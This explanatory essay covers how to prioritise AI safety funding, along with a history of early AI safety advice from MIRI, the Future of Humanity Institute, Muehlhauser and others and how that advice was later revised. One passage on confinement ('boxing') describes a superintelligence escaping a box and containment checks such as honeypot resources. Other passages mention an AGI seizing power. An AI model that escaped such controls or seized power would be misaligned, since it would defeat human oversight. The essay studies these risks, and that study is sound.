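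*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) defends the formal version of the method. It correctly notes that the identity holds for a returns curve of any shape, including one that stays flat until a project has covered its set-up costs. However, the essay concedes that people rarely know the curve. Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic returns also begins with thresholds, but it assumes that nobody knows their height. Campaigners who know roughly how many votes they lack, and what it would take to win them, can't rely on that argument.

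Set-up costs are a milder form of threshold. *A cause can be too neglected* (2020) discusses baitfish and the rodents fed to pet snakes. Seemingly nobody worked on either, which has drawbacks as well as advantages. A newcomer has to build up the knowledge from scratch, staff an organisation with beginners and win support for a problem that most people have never heard of. A donor who funds a suicide hotline, by contrast, can rely on existing organisations and experienced teachers. One comment on the essay suggests measuring neglectedness for the whole sum a donor plans to invest, instead of for a single dollar. A fund with $19 million to spend would then see that it could pass the law by itself, and a donor with $5 million would see that the outcome depends on other people.

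In politics, returns may keep rising for some time. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) argues that support often attracts more support, because each extra protester makes a demonstration more powerful and the cause harder to ignore. This would favour joining a movement that is already growing, at least until it has the majority it needs. Alignment research could also depart from the 1/R rule. *Against neglectedness* points out that if an almost correct solution is as fatal as none, nearly all the value arrives only when the last piece is in place. Every necessary hour of work then contributes equally, whether early or late.

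### Why has nobody funded it?

An intervention may lack money because well-informed people rejected it. According to *Neglectedness is not enough*, neglect is a good sign only if it has some cause unrelated to the problem's importance and tractability.

Suppose 30 of 100 ideas are good. Informed funders examine them all and support 80% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones. That leaves 6 good and 56 poor ideas unfunded, so an unfunded idea has about a 10% chance of being good. If nobody had examined the ideas, the chance would still be 30%, but a newcomer who sees only that an idea is unfunded can't tell which case applies.

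Some problems are neglected for reasons unrelated to their tractability. People tend to care less about distant strangers, future generations and animals, and they reason badly about small probabilities, so worthwhile work in these areas can easily go unfunded. The essay argues that problems like forecasting and the study of international cooperation are probably intractable, because few people pursue a breakthrough even though one would bring academic rewards and serve the interests of those who used it. That seems too quick, since academic disciplines can overlook things for reasons of fashion, but the neglect does put the burden of proof on whoever says the field is promising.

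How neglected an option looks also depends on how one describes it. A biotechnologist who commented on the 2023 essay about neglected solutions described a company that builds sensors from an unusual kind of molecule. Almost no other company makes those sensors, but a great many make laboratory tests that compete with them. An AI safety project can likewise look unique because of its method while a dozen others pursue the same result.

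A donor can often find out why an option is neglected by asking the people who passed it over. Someone may have tried it and quietly given up, or the other funders may have values that the donor doesn't share. Their reasons may also be out of date, since a technique that failed on AI models from three years ago could work on today's.

### Effort that does harm

People who use this method usually assume that extra work helps. For AI, this is often uncertain, because safety research can speed up dangerous capabilities and advocacy can backfire.

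Suppose that two interventions are equally important and tractable, but one receives $2 million a year and the other $20 million. With logarithmic returns the next dollar does ten times as much good in the neglected one, say 10 units against 1. Now give the neglected one a 40% chance of doing harm instead, where the harm is k times as large as the benefit would have been. Its expected value per dollar is

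0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10k = 6 − 4k.

| Size of the harm relative to the benefit (k) | Neglected option | Established option |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of harm | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 |

A dollar has more effect in a neglected field, and that applies to harm as well as benefit. If the potential harm is as large as the benefit, the neglected option's tenfold lead over an established one shrinks to twofold. If the harm is twice as large, a dollar spent on the neglected option does more expected damage than a dollar spent on the established one does good.

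The identity can account for harmful interventions because tractability can be negative. 80,000 Hours' scores are logarithms, and negative numbers have no real logarithm, so anyone who uses the scores has to consider harm separately, and should do so for the established option too.

A chance of harm doesn't always rule an option out. If a cheap study could show beforehand whether the neglected option helps, the donor would fund that option in the 60% of cases where it does and the established option otherwise, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 units per dollar. Without the study, the best choice is worth 2 units if k is 1 and 1 unit if k is 2. This is a strong argument for strategy work, though for some interventions no study could settle the question in time.

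A project can also be neglected because it is harmful. If nine funders hold back because they think it is dangerous, the tenth will find that no one else is funding it. The most optimistic funder is then the most likely to go ahead, and may be the one who has misjudged the danger.

### Money on the other side

When people disagree about what should happen, a count of total attention can include money from both sides. *Against neglectedness* mentions that some climate activists campaign for nuclear power and others against it. Even if their efforts cancelled out exactly, adding up their budgets would make climate change look less neglected. Counting lobbying by companies that oppose AI regulation would likewise make regulation look less neglected than it is.

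A simple model, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the money, shows the size of the error. Supporters of a law who have $10 million, against opponents with $50 million, have a one-in-six chance of winning. Another $1 million raises their chance by about 1.4 percentage points. If the amounts were reversed, another $1 million would raise it by only 0.27 points. Total attention is $60 million in both cases, but the extra $1 million raises the supporters' chance five times as much when they are the poorer side.

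80,000 Hours counts only money deliberately aimed at solving the problem, which excludes opponents' spending, but that spending still affects tractability. Suppose the supporters have $10 million and the opponents' budget falls from $50 million to $10 million. The law is as neglected as before under this rule, but the supporters' next million now adds 2.4 points instead of 1.4. The model also doesn't account for opponents possibly responding to new money with more of their own.

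### A first filter, then a specific estimate

*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* considers the method useful for quick comparisons of similar, narrow, well-defined problems, such as malaria and diabetes. Few AI interventions are that similar. But a donor who can't study all fifty proposals can sensibly use budgets and a rough guess at tractability to choose ten for a closer look. The budgets need to cover the same countries and years, and figures for one country or one year will mislead if an intervention gets most of its money elsewhere or its funding is growing quickly.

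For the proposals that remain, the donor can estimate what a particular sum would do. Suppose the donor offers $5 million to the campaign that needs $20 million and has $1 million. Using invented probabilities, there is a 25% chance that others supply the remaining $14 million after this gift, and a 5% chance that they supply the full $19 million without it. The gift therefore raises the law's chances by 20 percentage points.

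If there is also a 40% chance that the law does as much harm as its supporters expect it to do good, only a fifth of that gain remains, or 4% of the law's intended benefit. The donor should also subtract what the other donors' money would have done elsewhere, which is about 0.3% if they would otherwise have funded the monitoring programme. The campaign is then roughly five times as good as giving the $5 million to monitoring, compared with 19 times under the 1/R rule. The result depends mostly on whether other donors will follow and whether the law would do good, so the donor should investigate those two things before giving.

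## What did the early AI safety community recommend?

Between 2000 and 2014, most advice on reducing the risks from AI came from two small organisations. One was the Singularity Institute, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its stated aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion driven by self-improving machines (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The other was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom led until it closed in 2024. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) credits it with helping to bring superintelligent AI into bestsellers, serious academic study and the United Nations.

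Both worried mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks, including new ones. Nobody was close to building one, so their advice had to rely on argument.

Luke Muehlhauser's *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* (2012) turned those arguments into a practical guide for readers who already believe that preventing human extinction matters most and that AI is the most pressing threat. Muehlhauser considers AI the most pressing because dealing with AI risk could reduce every other existential risk, but not the other way round, and because AI could plausibly be the first such risk to arrive.

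### Meta-work, strategy work and direct work

The guide sorts possible actions into three kinds of work. Meta-work builds up money, skills and people that will be useful whatever needs doing later. Examples include starting a business to donate the profits, spending years improving at mathematics before attempting research, and founding a local discussion group. Strategy work involves modelling the situation and predicting the effects of different interventions to find out which would help. Direct work addresses the problem itself through technical research, politics or the development of particular technologies.

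The boundaries are fuzzy. Someone may raise awareness to bring in donations, spend the donations on strategy research, and learn from that research that a different kind of awareness-raising would help win a political fight.

Muehlhauser puts strategy before direct work because most researchers were unsure which interventions would help. Little analysis existed, and much of it was vague, cited almost nothing, used its author's own terminology, and was scattered across blogs, forums and mailing lists. The most productive researchers had no time to read a thousand messy posts. So Muehlhauser asks for people to write up the existing arguments clearly, compile bibliographies, and find journal editors who would publish on AI risk, so that academics could work on it without hurting their chances of tenure.

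A study of whether an action helps or harms can be worth buying even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of two options would do 100 units of good and the other 100 units of harm, and a donor can't tell which is which. Either choice has an expected value of zero. If the donor spends a tenth of the budget on a study that picks the right option 80% of the time, and the rest on the option it picks, the expected value rises to 0.9 × (80 − 20) = 54 units. But a study that does no better than a coin toss is a waste of money, and that was a real possibility for a technology that didn't exist yet. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field's proposals, cites evidence that experts had been terrible at predicting AGI.

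The guide lists many open questions, including how to forecast technology decades ahead, whether AGI would take off suddenly or gradually, whether researchers could use a confined AGI to help design a safe one, how countries might avoid an arms race, and which interventions to prioritise. Muehlhauser had already published a longer list in *AI risk & opportunity* in April 2012. It included economic models of self-improving machines, and he asked readers which important questions would be easiest to answer.

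In the discussion below the guide, Muehlhauser predicted that technical work would answer some of the strategic questions, such as how hard the problems are, which designs look promising and how much ordinary academics could take on. A reader replied that working out the mathematics of one route to AGI might teach us little about the dangers of the many others.

Experience around the Singularity Institute suggested that people who did only meta-work for a while often never moved on to anything else. Muehlhauser therefore advises people doing meta-work to give a small sum, perhaps $15 a month, to strategy or direct work to keep up the habit.

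### Nine candidates for direct work

Despite the uncertainty, the guide lists nine direct interventions that people had proposed, and for most of them it records a dispute.

The first recommendation was research into safe AGI designs, meaning systems whose own motives benefit people. Yudkowsky called such a system Friendly AI. Ben Goertzel, who worked on the open-source AGI project OpenCog, proposed a wrapper named GOLEM, which would let an AGI change itself only if it predicted that the change would serve its original goal better. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that human values are complex and hard to specify. They recommended building on theories of what people would ideally prefer rather than what they want now.

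In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubt that anyone could prove a design safe, because a proof would need big advances in mathematics, a formal definition of friendliness and probably a formal description of the physical world. They prefer to improve the odds of friendliness, partly by having human players in a virtual world teach an AGI ethics in stages, as one teaches a child. In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy agree that proofs might be impossible. Even a proof may not guarantee safety, since attackers have broken cryptographic protocols whose security proofs relied on assumptions that didn't hold in practice. Sotala and Yampolskiy still favour trying to prove safety, because they see no other way to be highly confident that a system is safe.

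Confinement, or "boxing", means limiting an AGI's access to the outside world. Muehlhauser worries that a superintelligence might always be able to think its way out of a box designed by people. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that a perfectly sealed box would be useless, because nobody could observe what was inside. They describe partial measures, such as mixing in questions whose answers are known, or leaving tempting resources where the system is forbidden to go. They think cheap, ready-made confinement software would be worth developing, because a team that built AGI unexpectedly might have made no other preparations. However, having such software could also lead careless teams to believe they had done enough.

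Promoting safety means persuading AI researchers to take the danger seriously. Muehlhauser added this strategy after the first draft. One reader called it the one clear winning strategy because it needed only ordinary social skills and was unlikely to do harm. Another objected that researchers who hear that AGI would be both dangerous and extremely powerful may dismiss the danger but believe in the power, and then work harder to build it.

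The sociologist James Hughes and others supported regulation, while Goertzel and Pitt, among others, opposed both regulation and outright bans. Goertzel and Pitt considered the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik", their term for an achievement that makes the prospect of AGI obvious to the public. Before it, they argued, no government would give up useful products. They found it absurd to imagine Washington forcing people back from Google to the AltaVista of 1997. Officials also wouldn't know which products to restrict, since a workshop of a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on tests for progress towards AGI. After it, they expected development to move faster than treaty negotiations. They thought a ban that some countries secretly broke might be worse than none, because it would leave AGI to the governments least concerned with ethics.

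Sotala and Yampolskiy take these obstacles seriously but still support regulation. They point out that governments have brought many technologies under international rules, and they consider an AGI arms race one of the worst possible scenarios. They also doubt that AGI would be as easy to hide as critics claimed, because advanced research tends to need investments large enough for others to notice.

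Fewer people supported a complete ban. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had argued in 2000 for giving up some lines of research, and the programmer Anthony Berglas later wanted to stop the development of faster computers as well. Muehlhauser doubted that such campaigns could overcome the economic and military incentives against them. Sotala and Yampolskiy reject a ban because they know of no general-purpose technology that humanity has given up for good. They report that Berglas no longer believes a ban would work. But they also mention the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that progress in computing depends on a small number of very expensive chip factories, which can't operate in secret and so are easy to regulate.

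Whole brain emulation would copy a human mind onto a computer by reproducing the brain in detail. The neuroscientist Randal Koene considered this safer than trying to design a safe AGI. Participants in a 2011 workshop concluded that speeding up emulation would probably increase the risk from AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss one possible reason, which is that the research could lead someone to AGI before any emulation was ready. If emulations came first, a team of emulated researchers running at high speed could have much more time to work on safety. The team would also have tremendous power, so everyone else would have to trust it.

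The last two proposals aim to improve people. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that AGI is more likely to behave well if its makers do, which led some people to favour moral education or even technology that gives people better motives. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that some AGIs might never adopt good values, however virtuous the society around them, just as therapy may fail to reform psychopaths. Others hoped to make people cleverer, in case making AGI safe was too hard for humans as they are. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu worried that cleverer people would also invent dangerous technologies sooner.

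Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that funding research into safe AGI should be the primary response. For the long term, they prefer systems that learn human values. In the meantime, they see promise in confinement, in systems that only answer questions, and in goals that are easy to satisfy, so that an AGI has little to gain from seizing power. But these measures help only a team that is already cautious and do nothing to stop a reckless team elsewhere, which is why regulation stays on the survey's list.

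### Should AGI come sooner or later?

The ninth candidate, changing the pace of AGI development, caused the sharpest disagreement. In 2002 Bostrom recommended differential technological progress, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the idea to AI research in 2012. They wanted work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety to outpace work on making AI more capable, so that people would know how to build a safe superhuman AI before anyone could build an arbitrary one.

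This plan suited a tiny community because it didn't require stopping anyone. Suppose 20 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities. Adding ten safety researchers would increase the number working on safety by 50%, while persuading ten capabilities researchers to quit would reduce the number working on capabilities by 0.1%. The guide therefore suggests funding safety research at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute.

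It isn't always clear which kinds of progress are protective. For example, Sotala and Yampolskiy write that better communication networks could give a hostile AGI more machines to break into, or could be more resistant to attack.

Goertzel and Pitt wanted to develop advanced AGI sooner. They expected computers, programming languages and algorithms to keep improving, so the later a project started, the faster it could turn the same ideas into a working AGI. An early project would advance slowly, giving researchers time to revise their theories of machine ethics at each stage. If serious work started late, people who cared little about ethics could rush ahead by brute force. Goertzel and Pitt judged in 2012 that practical work was in no danger of overtaking ethical theory.

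The choice between starting early and waiting depends largely on whether safety researchers need working prototypes to study. Suppose, with invented figures, that a design would take ten years to reach human level if work began in 2012 but only two if it began in 2030, and that solving safety takes five years of experiments on prototypes. Starting in 2012 would let researchers solve safety by 2017, five years before AGI arrived in 2022. Starting in 2030 would delay the solution until 2035, three years after AGI arrived in 2032. But if researchers could solve safety through theory alone, waiting until 2030 would give them ten more years before AGI arrived, and Muehlhauser and Salamon's approach would be better.

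The prototype argument also assumes that an early start leaves the rest of the world unchanged. An impressive early system could attract money and rivals, which would make the slow decade shorter than planned. Goertzel and Pitt expected AGI to receive more resources once it showed exciting abilities, though they thought work on its ethics would receive more too.

They also considered enforcing a steady pace with an "AGI Nanny", a system at least as intelligent as a human that would watch over the world and prevent anyone from building something more dangerous until people understood how to do it safely. They admitted that the Nanny might behave unpredictably and that it was unclear how it could come to power ethically. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that specifying its goals might be no easier than specifying any other AGI's.

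### Work that can't wait

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought this thinking to a much larger audience. Its last chapter, which an online reading group covered in *Superintelligence 29*, discusses what to do when there may be a deadline. Bostrom points out that the value of a discovery lies in having it earlier than we otherwise would. If superintelligent machines will one day solve many of the deep problems of mathematics and philosophy, people can leave those problems to them and should work now on the questions that need answers before such machines exist.

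Besides urgency and importance, Bostrom looks for two other qualities. The work should do good across a wide range of scenarios, because it was unclear whether many interventions would help or do harm. The problem should also be "elastic", meaning that one extra unit of effort would solve it much faster or much more fully. Making the world kinder, for example, is important, urgent and almost certainly good, but without some new idea about how to do it, extra effort would probably achieve little. Elasticity in this sense is close to dS/dR, the factor that combines tractability and neglectedness.

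Two activities best meet Bostrom's conditions. One is strategic analysis, especially the search for "crucial considerations", arguments that could reverse a view about whether some action is good at all. The other is capacity-building, or developing a group of able people and donors who take the future seriously and can change course as they learn more. Bostrom also supports some specific measures, such as technical safety research and better practices among AI developers. His two main priorities are nearly the same as Muehlhauser's strategy work and meta-work from two years earlier. Both are sensible while there is plenty of time, but they can't prevent a catastrophe until someone uses the analysis and capacity they produce.

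### Broad improvements as a rival

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether people who care about the distant future should concentrate on particular risks. In 2013 he contrasted targeted efforts, such as research on AI safety, with broad ones that make people more capable, better informed, better motivated or better at working together. A targeted effort helps only if the danger it addresses is real and its remedy works, while a society with better judgement can handle many dangers, including some that nobody has yet thought of. Beckstead thought broad work could rival targeted work and deserved more attention from people worried about the long run, though he didn't claim it was always better.

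Neglectedness is the main difficulty for this argument. Suppose governments spend $100 billion a year on some broad improvement, such as better schools, while AI safety gets $2 million. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar for schools does as much good as one for AI safety only if doubling the schools budget would prevent 50,000 times as much harm as doubling the AI safety budget. No programme can prevent more than 100% of the expected harm, so the extra dollar does more good in AI safety whenever doubling that budget would prevent more than 0.002% of the harm.

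Beckstead's case is stronger for broad work that hardly anyone funds. Muehlhauser's guide lists some of this work under meta-work, such as wider use of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and better analysis of other catastrophic risks. He writes that such work would almost certainly help with AI, but that later research might find much better options.

### Advice from interested parties

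These authors often considered neglectedness and tractability, though none multiplied the two. Muehlhauser wrote that the strategic questions had received "scant written analysis" and that the community needed many more people earning money to donate. Goertzel and Pitt complained that neither research funders nor individual researchers paid much attention to the ethics of AGI. Some authors questioned tractability when they argued that a box would not contain an AI or that a ban would not pass.

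The later method counts neglect in a cause's favor, but the early AI safety community didn't always do so. Muehlhauser knew of no group pushing for the regulation of AGI or for a ban. Under logarithmic returns, the first dollars spent on such a group would have been unusually valuable if its cause was winnable and good. To a reader of the guide, the gap meant that there was nobody to fund. A high-school student who commented on the guide was torn between AI risk and health charities. Health charities had good data and a known cost per life saved, while existential risk had far higher stakes but, as the student saw it, only one institution to support. The student counted this against the cause because it would be harder to switch if the work went badly.

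The people giving this advice often worked for organisations that would benefit from it. io9's *Can we build an artificial superintelligence that won't kill us?* introduces Muehlhauser as MIRI's executive director, and the guide recommends that donors fund the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute for all three kinds of work. Sotala was at MIRI when the survey recommended safe AGI research as the first choice. Goertzel and Pitt, who wanted AGI sooner, were building an AGI themselves.

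There are innocent explanations for this, since the field had very few organisations and people who think a problem is the most urgent in the world tend to work on it. But an outside donor would have struggled to tell whether the field was important and overlooked or only seemed important to its members. An independent review could help, and in May 2012 GiveWell's Karnofsky published one of the Singularity Institute that advised against donating.

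## Which of the early recommendations were revised, and why?

Karnofsky's 2012 review criticised the Singularity Institute and its picture of AI. The institute expected an agent that pursues a goal in the world, while Karnofsky thought developers might first build powerful "tools" that answer questions without acting on the answers. By 2015, Karnofsky was helping to direct money to the same field. In its first investigation of AI risk that year, Open Philanthropy still listed the tool argument among its uncertainties, but it had looked for arguments against preparing for the risk and found most of them unconvincing.

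Much of the early community's own advice changed too. The table shows seven revisions and the main cause of each.

| Earlier advice | Later advice | When | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a mathematical theory of safe AI | Run experiments on real models | 2015–2017 | New evidence about how developers would build AI |
| Earn money to donate | Work on the problem directly | From 2015 | Crowding, as large donors arrived |
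| Expect little from regulation | Research and propose policies | 2020–2023 | New evidence about what governments could regulate |
| Treat a ban as hopeless | Campaign for one | 2023–2024 | New evidence about public opinion, and shorter timelines |
| Warn AI developers of the danger | Ask whether the warnings sped up the race | From about 2017 | New evidence about AI companies, still disputed |
| Look for one complete solution | Combine measures that help even if they only partly succeed | 2023 | A different judgement of how hard the problem is |
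| Advise people on many world problems | Concentrate on advanced AI | 2025 | Shorter timelines |

Values played a part when 80,000 Hours widened its list of AI problems to include the treatment of digital minds, but a change of values was not the main reason for any of these revisions.

### From theory to experiments

In 2013 MIRI turned to full-time technical research on "agent foundations", a mathematical account of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. One topic was logical uncertainty. Someone who can't calculate the trillionth digit of pi can still sensibly give each of the ten possible digits a 10% chance, but nobody had a satisfactory general theory of such probabilities. MIRI feared that developers without this kind of basic understanding would make small early mistakes that were very hard to undo. Its director, Nate Soares, compared them to the way the designers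 of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text in the early 1970s, which was still causing security holes decades later.

The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit organisation, took a broader approach. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) drew on a conference the institute held in 2015. It recommended research in law and economics as well as computer science, and many of its examples were machines that people were already building. For instance, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could keep dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. Over 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting these priorities. The priorities still included theoretical research, and the longer *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* credits both MIRI's technical agenda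 and Muehlhauser's list of strategic questions.

Funding followed within months, when Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* about $7 million over three years for 37 teams, chosen from almost 300 proposals. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimates that about eight of the 37 projects would probably not have been funded without its contribution, and reports that six of those had gone fairly well after a year. The programme led to 43 peer-reviewed papers. But Open Philanthropy had become more concerned that some researchers were labelling work they would have done anyway as safety research. Grants for such work add little to the field but make it look less neglected.

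In 2016 Open Philanthropy also examined MIRI's theoretical work. MIRI submitted five recent results it considered especially good. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics reviewed the work. Open Philanthropy concluded that the total output was about what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

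Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the roughly $1.5 million a year that would have let MIRI grow quickly. It still made a grant because it was unsure of its own assessment, MIRI had been early to explain why aligning an AI's values with ours would be difficult, and hardly anyone else worked on the problem full-time.

Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the 2015 research priorities and then joined Open Philanthropy, quantified these doubts in 2017. Dewey gave a mature version of MIRI's theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping developers if they had little other alignment research to use, and lowered this to about 10% after accounting for the alternatives. The most promising alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which fit developers' existing methods. Dewey still wanted some of the theoretical work to continue, because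 few other funders would pay for it and even a 10% chance of solving part of such a large problem is valuable. MIRI already seemed to Dewey to be about the right size.

Later that year Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI anyway, with a grant of $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017). An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's result on logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance.

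Most of the field moved towards experiments. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describes largely theoretical work before 2014 and increasingly empirical work afterwards, as deep learning showed what advanced AI might look like. The advisers' condition about deep learning now looks likely to be met, which supports the change, as does Goertzel and Pitt's 2012 argument that safety researchers need working systems to study. MIRI worries that lessons from today's models may not carry over to much more capable ones, and experiments on today's models can't fully resolve that worry.

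### From earning to give to direct work

Muehlhauser's 2012 guide asked for many more people to earn money and donate it. This made sense when the field was tiny. As late as 2015, Open Philanthropy estimated that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, so a $50,000 donation raised their combined budget by 2.5%. The Future of Life Institute's grants then added roughly $2.3 million a year, and MIRI's 2017 grant added about $1.25 million a year. These grants brought the total to around $5.6 million, which the same donation would increase by only 0.9%. If returns are logarithmic, the donation does just over a third as much good as before.

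A small donor's gift also makes less difference if a large funder would otherwise have filled the gap. Dewey noted in 2017 that MIRI could grow as soon as it had more funds, but that money alone generally couldn't expand technical safety work. 80,000 Hours had done more than anyone to popularise earning to give, but in 2015 it said that only a small proportion of people should plan to do it for the long term.

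This revision depends on the balance between money and people, which can shift back. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, AI safety lost one of its biggest donors within days. Small donors can also support projects that a large foundation has rejected, so the foundation's money cannot fully replace theirs.

### From doubts about regulation to policy work

In 2012 Muehlhauser knew of no group pushing for AGI regulation. Three years later, in its first investigation, Open Philanthropy suggested that donors could fund research on law and policy but didn't mention campaigning for particular laws. Six of the Future of Life Institute's 37 grants went to policy and strategy projects, and Open Philanthropy thought it probably wouldn't have funded those six itself.

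Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argued in 2020 for a much larger field. Most writing had attributed AI risk to people who misuse a system or developers who build it carelessly. Dafoe added structural risks, which arise from the way people and institutions interact. The combustion engine led to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, though no single inventor or driver could have prevented them. AI could similarly make nuclear deterrence less stable, or push companies and countries to sacrifice safety to keep up with one another, and better alignment research would not remove these pressures.

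Competition often makes products safer when the buyer bears the risk, as when parents pay extra for safe car seats. But if an AI system endangers people who never bought it, its maker has much less reason to spend money on protecting them.

Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of governance research comes from things other than its written conclusions, such as trained experts, their contacts and their credibility with officials. He didn't expect anyone to write the right policy years in advance. Although H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and some of their political consequences in 1913, the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on details no one could have foreseen, including misunderstandings between governments and the characters of a few negotiators. It helped to have people who understood both the physics and the politics. But experts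 only have this value if officials listen to them when decisions have to be made.

In April 2023 Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, published twelve tentative ideas for American policy. They included licences for developing the most advanced models, tracking of the most powerful chips, tests by independent evaluators, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. The case for policy work had become stronger mainly because the work looked more tractable. In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt had objected that officials wouldn't know which products to restrict. By 2023, training a leading model took thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies could make, and a regulator can count chips much more easily than it can judge which research ideas are dangerous. Public interest had also risen after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

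### MIRI's campaign for a halt

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. After its work on agent foundations, it began a more practical research programme in 2017, which Soares said in December 2020 had "largely failed".

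In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. Duleba (2024) writes in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the aim is to persuade major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. If governments aren't ready for that, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

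MIRI had long put more hope in alignment than in an international halt, which it thought too difficult. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the organization had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement. GPT-4 was more capable than some MIRI staff had expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. The public had also reacted better than MIRI expected. When Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium in *TIME*, his article was the most visited on the magazine's site for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader began by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

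MIRI calls policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" but considers every other plan it knows of even less likely to work. Suppose, with invented figures, that it once gave alignment research a 5% chance of success and a halt 1%, and now gives them 1% and 3%. The halt would now be the better choice, although it would still almost certainly fail.

MIRI's own choice, however, should depend mainly on how much its staff can add to each chance. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented on roughly these grounds. She thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies were needed more urgently than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

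Readers also questioned the pessimism about alignment. One estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. A lack of progress by a few like-minded people is weak evidence that a problem is insoluble, since physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed they didn't need it. Another reader feared that MIRI would lose its credibility if alignment appeared to go well for a few years. A reply defending the strategy concedes that the case for government intervention would be much weaker if researchers could solve alignment in time.

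MIRI has kept to its new strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for the general public in September 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and two months later MIRI's governance researchers released a draft of an international agreement. The economic and military incentives that made Muehlhauser doubt a ban in 2012 remain, and have probably grown, but more people now want a ban.

### Did the warnings help start the race?

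The early community tried hard to make AI researchers take the danger seriously, and it reached some very influential people. The *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, lists Musk, DeepMind's three founders, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Muehlhauser as signatories. Later that year Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, partly because they didn't trust Google to control the technology alone. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. A reader of the 2012 guide had warned that researchers might believe AGI would be powerful but ignore its danger.

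In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, eight times as much as it gave MIRI that year, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Donors had already pledged OpenAI $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it some influence over how OpenAI handled safety and governance. It also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

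Critics argue that the grant lent respectability to a company that went on to speed up the race. The influence it bought was also fragile. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman but had to take him back within a week when staff and investors revolted. In the grant's favor, OpenAI's early safety team helped to develop training from human feedback, the kind of method Dewey had preferred to MIRI's theory. But this training also made language models better at following instructions and therefore much easier to sell.

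Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) makes the general case for supporting a careful AI company. Such a company could use its profits to pay for alignment research, develop safety practices that others copy, and give people who worry about the risks experience and credibility. It need not speed up the race much if it never releases anything more advanced than its rivals have. Karnofsky argues that most people who build AI don't care about existential risk, so they will carry on even if those who do stay away.

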